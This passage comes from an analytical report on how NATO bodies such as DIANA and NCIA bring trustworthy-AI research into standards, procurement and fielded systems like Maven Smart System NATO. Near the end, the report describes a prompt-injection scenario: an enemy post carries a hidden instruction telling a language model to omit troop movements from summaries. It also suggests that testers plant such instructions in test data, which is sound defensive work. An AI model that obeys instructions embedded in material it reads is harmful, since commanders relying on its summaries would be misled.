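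SET-269 shows that an ordinary research group without its own laboratory can express its results in the form that standards committees use. The draft's existence is not evidence that any navy has applied it. The draft has no standing until NATO promulgates it, and it would still be voluntary after that.

### NATO and civilian standards for AI in 2026

There is no public record of a NATO standard for the explainability, robustness or verification of AI, but one could exist without appearing on public lists. The list on the Standardization Office's website contained 1,149 items in November 2020 (copy in NATO, 2020), and it included only documents whose classification allowed them to appear there.

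In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, called for agreed standards on how nations train and document AI models, how they label intelligence that AI helped to produce, and what level of confidence is good enough for a given use. He was speaking at a conference on satellite imagery and mapping, as Breaking Defense reported in *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026). His call is evidence that the allies did not yet have the common standards they needed, at least for intelligence imagery.

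Lynch described two allies that each train a model on their own images, with their own labels and priorities, and then send contradictory reports to the same NATO commander. The commander would need to know each model's error rates and how common the targets are. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten sites of a certain kind hides a missile launcher. Model A detects 90% of launchers and raises a false alarm at 5% of empty sites. Model B detects 70% and raises a false alarm at 1%. At one site, Model A flags a launcher and Model B does not.

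If the launcher is there, the chance of this pair of reports is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. If it is not, the chance is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. Weighting each by how common such sites are gives the probability of a launcher:

(0.1 × 0.27) / (0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.0495) ≈ 0.38

Now suppose that B detects 95% of launchers. The first figure falls to 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability of a launcher falls to about 9%. The two reports haven't changed, but the commander might send a drone to look if the probability is 38% and move on if it is 9%. Without documentation of both models, the commander cannot tell which probability is right. The calculation also assumes that the models make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if both were trained on images from the same commercial satellites.

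The example also affects which kind of NATO document would be appropriate. A recommendation seemed suitable earlier for a fog test of one army's detector. But when several nations' detectors feed a shared picture, each commander depends on how the other nations tested theirs. Testing then becomes an interoperability issue, and the case for an agreement that nations ratify is much stronger.

NATO has standards for the data around the models. According to MRU, one of them, STANAG 5636, helps systems attach the same meaning to the information they exchange. Two headquarters could therefore agree that a record describes a missile launcher, but the standard would not help them decide whether the launcher is there.

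#### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Civilian bodies have moved further. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are publishing a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof described earlier. Part 3 covers statistical methods. The two organizations circulated it as a draft for comment in December 2025, under the title *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2025).

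The draft presents statistical methods as a complement to other methods. They can cover a much wider range of conditions than a proof can, including fog, snow and dusk, but they only sample those conditions.

Under the draft, developers first describe the domain of use (the inputs the system should handle) and the disturbances it is likely to meet. They set thresholds and justify them in writing. They then test each part of the domain against its own threshold, so that a good score in daylight does not hide a bad one in fog. The test data should be representative of the domain and, as far as practical, independent of the training data.

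Developers must also test disturbances one at a time where possible, and then in meaningful combinations, because separate tests can miss the way disturbances interact. The vehicle detector finds 95% of vehicles in clear daylight and 70% in fog, and might find 85% at dusk. If each disturbance removed the same proportion of detections whether or not the other was present, the detector would find 0.70 × 0.85 / 0.95, or about 63%, in fog at dusk. But both disturbances weaken the shadow this detector relies on, so it might find only 40% when tested in those conditions.

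Some of the draft's other provisions fit military equipment well. Engineers often simplify a network's arithmetic so that it will run on a small processor, such as one on a drone, but this can make the network less robust. The draft recommends checking the network again after such a change. If a network continues to learn in service, its operators must test it on both the old and the new data, so that a detector that adapts to a foggy coast does not get worse over dry land without anyone noticing. The draft also distinguishes unusual conditions inside the intended domain from conditions outside it. In its example, a speech recogniser is built for the German of Germany, so background noise is an unusual condition inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. An army that sends a detector trained on summer images to the Arctic is also using it outside its intended domain.

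A buyer could therefore take a good deal of a contract clause from the series, though not all of it.

| Part of the clause | What the ISO/IEC draft provides | What the buyer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A duty to set and justify one | The number |
| Operating conditions | A method for describing the domain and its disturbances | The terrain, weather and enemy tactics that the army expects |
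| Test data | Rules on representative data and on separation from training data | The images, and a way to keep them from the supplier |
| Acceptance evidence | Statistical measures of how far performance drops | Who runs the test, and what evidence will count |

The series cannot serve as a defence standard by itself. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) surveyed civilian AI standards and found that most are general rather than specific to a sector, and that most work on trustworthy AI still covers only supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. Even a specialized aviation standard in preparation was limited to supervised learning in its first version. Such standards would suit the vehicle detector but would be less helpful for a system that learns tactics by trial and error in a simulator. ISO/IEC 24029 also covers only robustness,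 so it would not help a buyer assess the 17 methods of human control that HFM-330 collected.

Despite these gaps, NATO could use the series fairly easily. A STANREC may consist of a cover document that lists a civilian standard, and part 2 has been available since 2023. A committee would only have to recommend that allies assess neural networks in the same way, without drafting a test method, finding an enemy's likely attacks or agreeing on a passing score. There is no public record of such a recommendation. In 2021 NATO promised to work with international standards bodies to make military and civilian AI standards consistent, and allied experts may be doing so through their national delegations.

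Adopting ISO/IEC 24029 would improve a ministry's purchases without necessarily transferring any STO research. The documents that the draft incorporates into its requirements are all ISO/IEC standards. An STO researcher who also sits on a national standards committee could have influenced the text, but that would be very hard to trace. So, on public evidence, STO findings on trustworthy AI remain at level 0 by the standards route too. Lynch's remarks support a stronger conclusion for intelligence imagery, where evidently no common standard carried such findings in May 2026.

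### Why a learned model is harder to standardize than a signal

The JANUS signal format is a convention for which sounds represent which data. It works because everyone follows it, and engineers could have chosen other sounds without much harm. A robustness test, however, is based on the claim that a model which passes will also perform well in the field, and that claim can be wrong even if every ally agrees to it.

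The results are also less definite. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology noted in its outline for a proposed standard on AI testing that evaluations often reveal tendencies or likelihoods rather than definite measures, and that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable. The number of conditions is another difficulty. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light, three distances and two types of terrain make 120 combinations. At 200 images for each, a full test would need 24,000 images and still not include snow on a vehicle's roof or a camouflage net.

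JANUS is freely available online, as a common language has to be. But an army would be unwise to publish the exact attacks and thresholds in its tests, since an enemy could design an attack just outside them. However, a standard that most suppliers cannot read will have little effect on what they build.

Another objection is that AI is developing faster than rules and standards, which Nguyen listed among the main challenges for NATO. If the certification standard begun in 2023 took as long as JANUS, it would appear in 2032 or 2033. By then, a supplier that retrained its model every three months would have released at least 36 versions. NATO's plan for faster adoption allows at most 24 months to bring a new product into service.

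Supporters of standards have a good answer to part of this, which is to standardize the test method instead of the model. The ISO/IEC draft does so. It sets no universal score and names no model, so it would not go out of date when a supplier retrains. It would also let the allies publish the general procedure while keeping their own images, attacks and passing scores classified.

The drawback is that a supplier can follow the method and still deliver a poor product. A team might set a threshold of 60% in fog, justify it in the documentation, score 65% and pass. Only a buyer who insists on a higher threshold can prevent this, so a shared method reduces a ministry's work, but the ministry must still judge whether the thresholds are high enough.

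Lynch's proposals suggest another answer: standardizing first the parts of AI that most resemble a signal. JANUS guarantees only that sender and receiver use the same format, and noisy water can still drown out a message. The allies could similarly agree on a common form for describing a model, listing its training data, its test conditions and its error rates under each condition. The form would not make any model more accurate, but a commander with two conflicting reports could use its figures to weigh them.

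The allies also have a way to enforce such a form. Under the Alliance Digital Strategy, national systems for forces assigned to NATO must comply with agreed interoperability standards, and the strategy's guidance becomes mandatory for nations that join NATO's shared operational networks. If a model description became one of those standards, a nation would have to supply it to send AI-assisted reports over a shared network. NATO has not publicly set such a condition, but doing so could create an incentive for AI similar to the commercial one modem makers had to adopt JANUS.

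JANUS took nine or ten years, including the time to invent it, so a committee that starts from an existing civilian method could move faster. Nations ratify a cover document that is separate from the standard itself, and NATO can issue new versions of the standard under the same cover. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Katalog chinnih standartiv NATO*, which lists NATO standards in force in August 2026, includes a 2004 agreement covering a manual of experimental naval tactics that had reached version 24 in December 2025. It also includes a guide to mine warfare in Belgian waters dated 1971.

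Frequent revision would be harder for an AI test than for a tactics manual. If a new version of the test added a stronger attack, an unchanged detector that scored 70% under the old version might score 30% under the new one. The allies would have to record which version produced each score and rerun the old models before comparing scores. For a fielded system, they would need to keep the test images, the exact software and people who know how to use both.

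## The DIANA accelerator and its test centres, 2022 to 2026

A company can sell AI to an army without waiting for a NATO standard, and the allies set up DIANA partly to make such sales easier. They approved its charter in April 2022, and it became a NATO body in July 2023. DIANA decides which companies get its grants, introductions and test facilities, although it cannot make a defence ministry buy anything. It could bring trustworthy-AI research into service, for example by asking companies for evidence of robustness or paying a test centre to apply an STO group's method.

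### From a challenge to a buyer

DIANA starts with a challenge, a public description of a military problem. Under the charter, the official who develops it may go ahead only if there is a strong prospect that NATO or several allies will adopt the results. Companies then submit proposals. DIANA considers only technology at readiness level 4 or above, meaning that the main parts already work together in a laboratory. Evaluators score a short proposal and then a longer one. Applicants who pass both stages present their idea to a panel with technical, military and commercial expertise.

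Each winner receives €100,000 and joins a six-month programme at an accelerator site. Defence Online reported that Britain's site took eight companies for 2026, all working on operations where an enemy interferes with radio signals. The network had 16 sites and more than 200 test centres, according to Science|Business' *Innovators hope Nato’s Diana scheme will open doors*.

During the programme, a company can have a test centre check its product against the needs of military users, and DIANA can cover the cost with a separate grant. An annex to each grant agreement lists the tests, and the company must report on them within 30 days of finishing. The company must also give DIANA a report on the full six months. This report covers the company's own assessment of its achievements, its progress in technology readiness, the military use of its product and its commercial prospects, but not error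 rates.

DIANA then picks a smaller group for a second phase, now called the Mission Track. These companies can receive up to €300,000 more to demonstrate their products and to work with investors and users on how an armed force might buy them. DIANA can also award follow-on contracts through its Rapid Adoption Service. Start-ups that need more capital can turn to private investors or to the NATO Innovation Fund, a separate €1 billion fund that NATO describes as another way for allies to work with new suppliers.

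### Applicants, grants and spending

DIANA has grown quickly. The figures below come from its audited accounts and announcements, except for the figure of 3,680 applications, which comes from DSEI Gateway News' *NATO DIANA downselects record number of companies for 2026* (2025).

| Year of the challenges | Applications | Companies admitted | Companies in the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (pilot) | – | 44 | 10 |
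| 2024 | over 2,600 | 73 | 14 |
| 2025 | 3,680 | 150 | 15 |

The accounts list 73 companies for the 2024 challenges, while NATO DIANA (2025) later gave the number as 72. DIANA doubled its intake the next year, but NATO DIANA (2026) announced only one more place in the second phase. About one company in ten now reaches that phase, compared with almost one in four in the pilot.

DIANA spent €24.5 million in 2024, up from €9.4 million in 2023, according to the *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025) from NATO's independent board of auditors. In 2024 it awarded €7.4 million in 74 first-phase grants, €3 million to ten second-phase companies and about €1 million for testing. In its early days it also relied on a €22 million interest-free loan from SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, according to the *IBAN Audit Report on the 2023 Financial Statements* (2025).

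Testing therefore received about 9% of the money that DIANA awarded to companies in 2024. Divided evenly among the 74 first-phase grants, the testing money comes to roughly €13,500 each. Even at a hypothetical €1 an image, the 24,000 images needed for a full test of the vehicle detector would cost more than that average. Many DIANA companies make batteries or medical sensors and need different tests, so the average is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the testing money pays for short trials more often than exhaustive ones.

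NATO's auditors approved the accounts but criticised DIANA's control of its grants. For the testing money, DIANA's only proof of spending was invoices from the companies. It had no invoices from the test centres and no proof that anyone had paid them. DIANA replied that it accepted a company's invoice only after receiving and accepting a test report, and it agreed to tighten its rules. The criticism does not imply that companies skipped the tests. By its own account, DIANA holds these test reports, which would be the best evidence of whether anyone had used an STO method on a DIANA product.

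### What DIANA asks companies to prove

NATO DIANA scores short proposals for its 2027 programme on fit with the challenge, validity, feasibility, coherence, and potential for both civilian and military use. For longer proposals, it also scores novelty, military relevance and impact, commercial prospects, and the company's resources. Explainability, robustness and verification are not named criteria. A good evaluator might ask how well a detector works in fog when judging a proposal's validity, but a company with only a few pages has more reason to write about novelty, which it knows will be scored.

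Some of the challenges have come closer to trustworthy AI. NATO DIANA's *2024 DIANA Challenge Programme* (2024) included a data security challenge that invited ways to protect AI systems' data from manipulation. This bears on robustness, because an enemy who can alter training images might teach the vehicle detector to ignore any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. The sensing challenge sought sensors that would be more accurate and reliable in changing conditions, including bad weather, so a detector that worked in fog would have been a good fit. However, none of the five challenges was about explaining a system's output, and the call set no minimum score for detectors.

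The call for the 2026 programme had ten topics, including uncrewed systems and "data assisted decision making". DIANA wanted its challenge statements to be as non-prescriptive as possible so that companies could propose unexpected solutions, according to Digital Nova Scotia's *DIANA’s Launches 2026 Challenges* (2025). That is a sensible way to attract new ideas, but DIANA could leave the method open and still specify the test. For example, it could ask for any device that finds 85% of vehicles in fog, whether it uses a camera, radar or microphone.

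#### The challenge for NATO's command software

In April 2026 DIANA launched a challenge much closer to a fielded AI system, seeking software to extend platforms such as Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO), which Allied Command Operations already used. The call was open for about two weeks. *DIANA's Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters Challenge* required products at readiness level 7 or above. The listed criteria included technical maturity, innovation, integration with existing platforms and military impact, but again not explainability, robustness or verification.

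The selected companies had six months. They would first hold workshops with NATO commands and get an assessment of what security accreditation would require, then connect their software to a cloud environment that simulates the real platforms and demonstrate it. Successful companies could receive contracts for prototypes and even full deployment without another competition. The demonstration may therefore be the last point at which a buyer compares products. Judging by its public requirements, accreditation does not test whether a system's answers are right.

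NATO DIANA's *Decision Superiority for NATO warfighters* (2026) illustrates the need with a scenario in which radar picks up a small drone near a civilian airport. The platform combines the radar track with coarse video, calculates a high probability that the drone is hostile and requests an officer's permission to neutralise it. Analysts check the data's source and reliability before anyone decides. People therefore keep a role, but the challenge does not require the software to show them why it reached its conclusion, or its makers to prove that a "high probability" is accurate.

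A simulation can easily make such a probability look better than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software recognises 95% of hostile drones and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half the drones in the demonstration are hostile, 95% of its alerts will be correct. Near a real airport, perhaps one drone in 50 is hostile:

(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.28

Only 28% of the alerts would then be correct, although the software has not changed. NATO's assessors could catch this by asking for results at several rates of hostile drones, which would take an extra afternoon in a simulator.

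DIANA could also ask for such evidence at its test centres, which the revised AI strategy gave a part in an alliance-wide testing network. Under the provisions that NATO's auditors quote, each company's annex determines which tests it takes. An annex could include a robustness test, but none of those provisions requires an AI company to take one.

### Three companies

NeuralAgent, a German company in the 2026 programme, makes software that lets groups of drones cooperate and make decisions when their radio links are poor. Its founder, Onur Deniz, said in NATO DIANA's *Autonomy & Unmanned Systems* (2026) that DIANA had helped the company validate this cooperation in representative military settings and demonstrate "trustworthy AI swarms". The article reports no test results and does not explain what makes the swarms trustworthy. Operating with poor radio links is a form of robustness, but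 it does not show what the drones would do if an enemy deceived one of them, or whether an operator could learn why the group chose a target.

Arcani, a British company, makes technology that detects drones by their sound. The technology appeared at the NATO exercise Steadfast Dart in Germany in 2026. Arcani's chief executive, Harry Howe, said in June that the company was taking part in demonstrations and contract negotiations with some of the world's largest defence organisations. NATO DIANA did not name the organisations. The product is therefore at the trial stage, and a sale is possible.

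Arcani's approach also shows how a company can improve robustness without research on neural networks. Suppose that in fog a camera finds 70% of drones and a set of microphones finds 60%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of drones and find 88%. They will also produce more false alarms, and both may fail at once, for instance in a storm. But adding a different kind of sensor is a well-understood remedy that a small company can sell, and an army may reasonably prefer it to a more robust camera model.

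In July, NATO DIANA (2026) selected ten companies for the MSS NATO challenge, including Onebrief, which makes military planning software. More than 400 companies had applied, according to *Onebrief Selected for NATO's Decision Superiority Challenge* (Lackey, 2026), an announcement by Onebrief's chief operating officer. The selected companies were to demonstrate their software by December 2026, and NATO's commands would then assess how useful it could be to operations. Even if Onebrief's demonstration in a simulated setting succeeded, its addition would not yet be a fielded system.

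### Possible routes from the STO

DIANA's mandate requires it to use what nations and NATO bodies, including the STO, already have, but its entry rules make direct use of the STO's work difficult. Universities and non-profit groups cannot apply to the annual programme, and the MSS NATO challenge also excluded public sector organisations. An STO task group is not a company, so someone would have to found one or persuade an existing company to use the group's results.

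A company could license work that began in an STO group, or read the published report. Neither the selection criteria nor the quoted grant terms would reveal this, because they do not require a company to state where its ideas came from. NATO DIANA sought "commercially available" AI models for the MSS NATO challenge, which suggests it expected the core technology to come from the market.

The research may be more likely to reach DIANA through people. DIANA's selection panels include technical experts, and allies have lent it staff to manage challenges. Some of these people may have served on STO groups. The test centres include universities and research institutes, the same kinds of institution that supply the STO's experts. A scientist who had spent three years measuring how detectors fail in fog would probably use the same method to test a start-up's detector. A test report that named the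 method would be enough to prove the link.

DIANA's selection criteria, its challenge statements of 2024 and April 2026, and the audits of its accounts provide no proof that it has used STO findings on trustworthy AI. On that evidence, the findings remain at level 0 by this route, and DIANA seems to draw mainly on a separate supply of commercial technology. The lack of public proof is only weak evidence of non-use, because calls and accounts rarely discuss test methods.

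### The Rapid Adoption Action Plan

In June 2025, allied leaders endorsed NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which aims to bring new technology into service faster. It sets a general limit of 24 months from identifying a need to acquiring a product and integrating it into the armed forces. Market research should take about three months. Testing and integration should be finished within 12 months of a buyer finding possible products. If the stages follow one another, about nine months remain for everything else, including the contract. The limits can vary with the type of product and its maturity.

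A few months earlier, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE had asked for more. *Redefining Defence Innovation* (2025) called for purchases to take months or even weeks instead of years, and for at least 25% of the allies' common budgets to go to emerging technologies. DIGITALEUROPE's members would benefit from both changes.

If an STO task group started on the day an army identified a need and took its full three years, its report would appear a year after the product was due in service. The plan therefore favours research that is already finished when the need arises and ready for testers to use. A dataset such as SAMPLE or a scripted attack would qualify, but HFM-330's list of 17 methods of human control would need more work first.

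Under the plan, allies will also move, where appropriate, from detailed requirements fixed at the start to "iterative problem-based procurement", in which a buyer describes a problem and refines the solution with the supplier. Claudio Palestini, who heads technology adoption in NATO's armaments division, explained the change at a 2026 conference by saying that NATO sometimes awards a contract after several months, only to find that the requirements behind it may be obsolete, AFCEA reported.

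A looser specification may never include a robustness threshold, which removes part of the usual path from trustworthy-AI research into service. But a buyer who works closely with a supplier can discover a problem with fog in the third month and add a test for it without reopening a 200-page specification. Whether looser specifications help or hurt depends largely on whether someone on the buyer's team knows what to test.

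#### Risk, ranges and Task Force X

In the plan, the allies agreed to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks". An army takes an acquisition risk when, for example, it buys small numbers of ten new detectors knowing that six may prove useless, because it may lose money. Sending a unit into fog with a detector that misses 30% of vehicles is an operational risk, and the unit bears it. The plan does not ask allies to accept more operational risk, and it requires adoption to follow NATO's principles of responsible use, which it mentions once. But the plan also shortens testing, and testing is what keeps a bad purchase from endangering the people who use it.

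The plan supports those shorter tests partly through NATO Innovation Badges, which products can earn by passing through DIANA's test centres, military exercises or similar trials. The badges are meant to show a product's maturity and readiness, but the plan does not define one for accuracy or robustness.

The NATO Innovation Ranges simulate field conditions and are permanent, so companies can return repeatedly. This helps AI engineers, who can retrain a model after a failure and test it again at the same site for comparison. Task Force X places more mature products alongside conventional forces so that deployed units can learn to use them. In July 2026, NATO reported that the pilot of the ranges was under way and called the first Task Force X, in the Baltic, successful. NATO did not say how it measured success, so it is unclear from the statement whether the trials examined how the systems'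 AI behaved in poor conditions or under attack.

At the same summit, the allies agreed to link innovation challenges and trials to contracting routes identified in advance. This addresses a common complaint from start-ups that successful trials do not lead to contracts. It also makes the trials more important, because a product that impresses its users may go straight to a contract.

### Fast trials and rare failures

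Supporters of fast trials argue that soldiers discover problems researchers would not think of. For example, researchers may spend a year studying how a drone's detector performs in fog and never learn that operators switch it off because it drains the battery. Trials can also keep pace with frequent software updates, which a three-year study cannot. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the SHAPE task force responsible for MSS NATO, said "we prototype fast, we test with the people who fight" in NATO DIANA's announcement of the ten companies.

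The argument is strong for usefulness and for frequent faults. A battery problem that affects every flight will show up on the first day. It is much weaker for rare failures. Suppose a decision tool gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 decisions, and always in the same unusual situation: at dusk, in fog, with a decoy nearby. The situation accounts for 1% of decisions, and the tool fails in one in ten of those. For a failure that occurs with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent decisions is:

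1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A unit that makes 20 decisions a day with the tool makes 420 in three weeks.

| Trial | Decisions observed | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for three weeks | 420 | 34% |
| One unit for one week, before a software update | 140 | 13% |
| Ten units for three weeks | 4,200 | 98.5% |
| Staged cases at dusk, in fog, with a decoy | 60 | 99.8% |

The three-week trial would probably end with satisfied users and no sign of the problem. The failure would then occur about once every 50 days in service, at 20 decisions a day. Even the 34% assumes that staff notice whenever the tool is wrong. If they recognise only half of its dangerous answers, the chance falls to 19%.

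A larger trial considerably improves the odds of observing a failure, which is a good argument for getting software to many units early. This works only if the units record their failures and the supplier doesn't change the software during the trial. Weekly updates would undo much of the benefit because each version would have a shorter record. An update might fix the failure, but the new version would have made too few decisions for anyone to tell.

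The staged test is by far the most efficient. Its sixty cases reveal more than 420 ordinary decisions do, because all of them fall where the tool is weak. The hard part is knowing which situation to stage. Trials can help, since a unit's complaint about dusk may be the first clue. Research on how models fail can also help, and an STO group's work would be most useful to DIANA or an innovation range here.

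Longer studies are not necessarily better at finding rare failures. A group that tested its detector for three years in clear weather would learn nothing about the decoy. The plan's 12-month limit leaves enough time for careful testing, because a range could stage 60 cases in a few weeks of suitable weather, or faster with a simulator. A buyer who links a trial to a contract in advance, as the allies agreed to do in July 2026, could make those cases a condition of the purchase.

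## AI systems fielded by NATO's communications agency, 2021 to 2026

NCIA was probably the most direct way for research findings on trustworthy AI to reach systems in service. It buys systems that NATO itself will run, so it can make a robustness test a condition of purchase without having to persuade any defence ministry. It also employed its own AI specialists years before it bought the command software MSS NATO, and it began a joint AI project with the STO in 2022.

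### NCIA's laboratories and its scan with the STO

The joint project was a horizon scan, a broad survey of a technology and what it could mean for armed forces. Guarguaglini reports in *NATO Launches Strategic AI Initiative for Horizon scanning* that more than 80 experts from defence research institutes, companies and universities attended the opening workshop in The Hague. They also visited NCIA's Data Science and AI Labs, where engineers demonstrated AI they had trained on NATO data and discussed the practical side of building AI for defence.

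The visit was a good opportunity for informal transfer, but the public accounts do not show that any took place. Guarguaglini and Demarest, who covered the launch for the defence news site C4ISRNET, wrote too early to report any findings, and neither named a laboratory project that had become a regular service. A scan is also more useful for showing leaders where a technology is heading than for giving a buyer a test. These accounts do not support rating any STO finding above level 0.

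NCIA also worked with industry on an AI Masterclass for NATO staff, which its magazine NITECH (2024) promoted as a way to give decision-makers a basic understanding of AI. This could help when buying systems, because an officer who knows to ask for the error rate in fog is less likely to accept a good average across all conditions.

Allied Command Transformation, which develops NATO's future capabilities, has given staff two AI tools of its own. Its *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI FELIX, which reads incoming correspondence, tags each document with details such as its subject and classification, and sends it to the right team. By April 2025, the command had extended the tool to several NATO commands. It reports that FELIX cut processing time by 80% and tags documents better than people do, but it gave no error rate. If FELIX handled 300 documents a day and sent 98%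 of them to the right team, it would send 6 a day to the wrong team. The team that received a document by mistake would probably notice, but the intended team would have no sign that it was missing.

The other tool, AIDA, answers questions from hundreds of thousands of files on NATO's classified network and cites the documents it used. The citations provide a modest form of explainability, because an officer can check the cited files but cannot tell from them which relevant files AIDA overlooked. The command co-chairs the DARB, so people responsible for NATO's principles of responsible use were close to the work on both tools. However, the command did not mention a DARB review of either tool or any STO work behind them, so its account is much better evidence that NATO uses AI than that it uses the STO's findings about AI.

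### Buying and installing Maven

NCIA's best-documented AI system is MSS NATO, which it bought from Palantir for use by Allied Command Operations. It finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined the requirement, making it one of the fastest purchases in NATO's history, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). When NCIA announced the deal on 14 April, it expected the command to start using the software within 30 days. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* reports that NATO did not disclose the price. Palantir's separate $480 million Maven contract of 2024 is with the US Army, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

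NCIA bought Maven in six months, which left little time to invent new tests, but the software already existed. A SHAPE representative told the defence publisher Janes (2025) that Maven was "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". A buyer can run finished software on several hundred test images in a few days, so the speed of the purchase is only weak evidence that NCIA skipped such tests.

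NATO first used MSS NATO in an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence, in May 2025. It also planned to demonstrate the software that spring at an annual event where allies test whether their systems can exchange data, but an official told Janes that, for technical reasons, it would not undergo official testing there alongside other systems. The software passed acceptance testing with its operators in July. In August, Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, said that Allied Command Operations' first real test of the technology was still to come, in Steadfast Duel, a larger exercise later that year (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025).

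That order is not necessarily a mistake. An acceptance test usually checks whether the software does what the buyer asked for, and an exercise shows whether a headquarters can use it under pressure. But neither would show how well a detector works in fog unless someone had planned to test that.

Maven training ran alongside the exercises. In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which directs NATO's largest headquarters exercises, trained more than 100 people in separate courses for general users and developers. The developers, who included NCIA engineers, worked with Palantir on the software. In January 2026 NRDC-ITA, the corps headquarters in Italy that then led NATO's rapid-reaction force, finished its own Maven course (NRDC-ITA, 2026).

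By March 2026 NATO had installed the software at SHAPE and at its joint command in Brunssum, the Netherlands, and the joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, was next. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, told Rozouvan that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (*NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end*, 2026). He also urged care over how people put data into the system and take it out.

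MSS NATO reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NCIA confirmed in a letter four days later that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published in November, calls the milestone initial operating capability. SHAPE's description is probably more reliable because SHAPE uses the system, and the word "technical" may explain the difference. The software met the command's requirements, but NATO had not finished introducing it at all the subordinate headquarters.

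David said the software had more than 10,000 users in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. By 30 November 2026 everyone in Allied Command Operations could use it, and NATO expected to extend it to the rest of its organisation, although Forces News found that some staff still preferred their old tools. On the same day, Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland had signed its own national contract for Maven, separate from NATO's.

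### What the software does, and where it can mislead

MSS NATO is more like a shared workspace than a single AI model. It gathers data from previously separate systems, and staff use many different applications to work with that data. Forces News compares it to a smartphone that takes apps from many suppliers. AFCEA reported that David's team had connected 15 NATO systems by June 2026. Only some of the applications use AI, so the reliability of the answers may vary from one application to another.

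#### Combining reports

The software first has to fit data from different systems into one scheme, called an ontology. David explained in NITECH that the ontology defines objects and how they relate. For example, it might classify a jet as an air platform that carries certain weapons. Without it, an application that works on one system's data could not interpret another's.

Merging data can lead to counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that an enemy battalion has moved into a forest, and that a report of vehicles there is six times as likely if the battalion has moved as if it has not. Two independent reports multiply the odds by 6 twice, from 1:9 to 36:9, or a probability of 80%. If both reports come from the same satellite image, the odds rise only to 6:9, or 40%, but a map that displays two symbols looks the same in both cases.

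MSS NATO should help because it records where each item came from, how it changed and which application changed it. An analyst who used this record, called data lineage, to trace the two reports back would find that both came from the same image. David wrote that lineage serves "the moral and operational imperative of being able to explain any decision".

Lineage can show that a certain model labelled a certain image "tank" at 14:05, but not why the model applied that label. It corresponds to the record that *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* predicted armed forces would need, but it doesn't give a commander an explanation to use in judging the label. David did not cite that paper, and Palantir has specialised in managing data for two decades, so the resemblance is poor evidence of a link.

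#### Detecting objects in images

Maven began as American software that recognised objects in surveillance video. According to Breaking Defense, the Maven Smart System split off from that project in 2021 to organise data from many sources, and a US intelligence agency still runs the image-analysis programme. DefenseScoop reported in *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* that NATO warned against confusing its purchase with that programme.

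A separate supplier seems to have added image detection to the NATO system. ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), an automated summary of Palantir blog posts, reports that the French company Safran.AI connected its satellite-image detection software to MSS after an industry event in November 2025. The summary does not establish whether NATO analysts rely on it in their daily work.

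CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a feature in the American version that lets people check labels that AI has put on images. This is a useful safeguard, but it can't reveal objects the AI failed to label. The vehicle detector described earlier finds 70 of 100 vehicles in fog. Suppose it also raises 20 false alarms and analysts reject 18 of them. The share of correct labels rises from 78% to 97%, which makes the system look very reliable, but the other 30 vehicles remain undetected because analysts had no label to check. A unit could estimate how many vehicles are missed this way by having someone search a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing.

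#### Answering with language models

SHAPE reports that the platform can run any AI model and names two developers, Mistral AI of France and Meta of the United States. Language models, which generate text, can summarise reports and answer questions about them. The models' mistakes are hard to spot because their writing is fluent even when it is false.

Small error rates also add up in long documents. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported by the sources, and errors are independent, a five-claim answer is fully supported about 90% of the time, and a 50-claim briefing only about 36% of the time. The officer reading the briefing needs to know which claims to check first, and an overall accuracy figure of 98% doesn't identify them.

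An enemy could also plant instructions in the data the model reads. According to Breaking Defense, the American version of the software combines secret data with public data, including social-media reports of local unrest. If NATO's version does the same, an enemy could publish a post about bread prices that also contains an instruction to leave troop movements out of any summary. A person would find this odd, but a language model might follow the instruction. Testers can check for this weakness by planting similar instructions in test data. They would have to repeat the test whenever NATO changed the model, because a new version may fail a test that the old one passed.

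#### Warning and planning

NATO also wants the software to detect changes. РБК-Україна's *НАТО включає штучний інтелект Palantir для моніторингу російських військ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article in The Times, gives the example of a Russian airborne division moving closer to Estonia. The system would combine satellite, drone and radar data to detect the movement, then alert commanders. In a war, it could also suggest targets.

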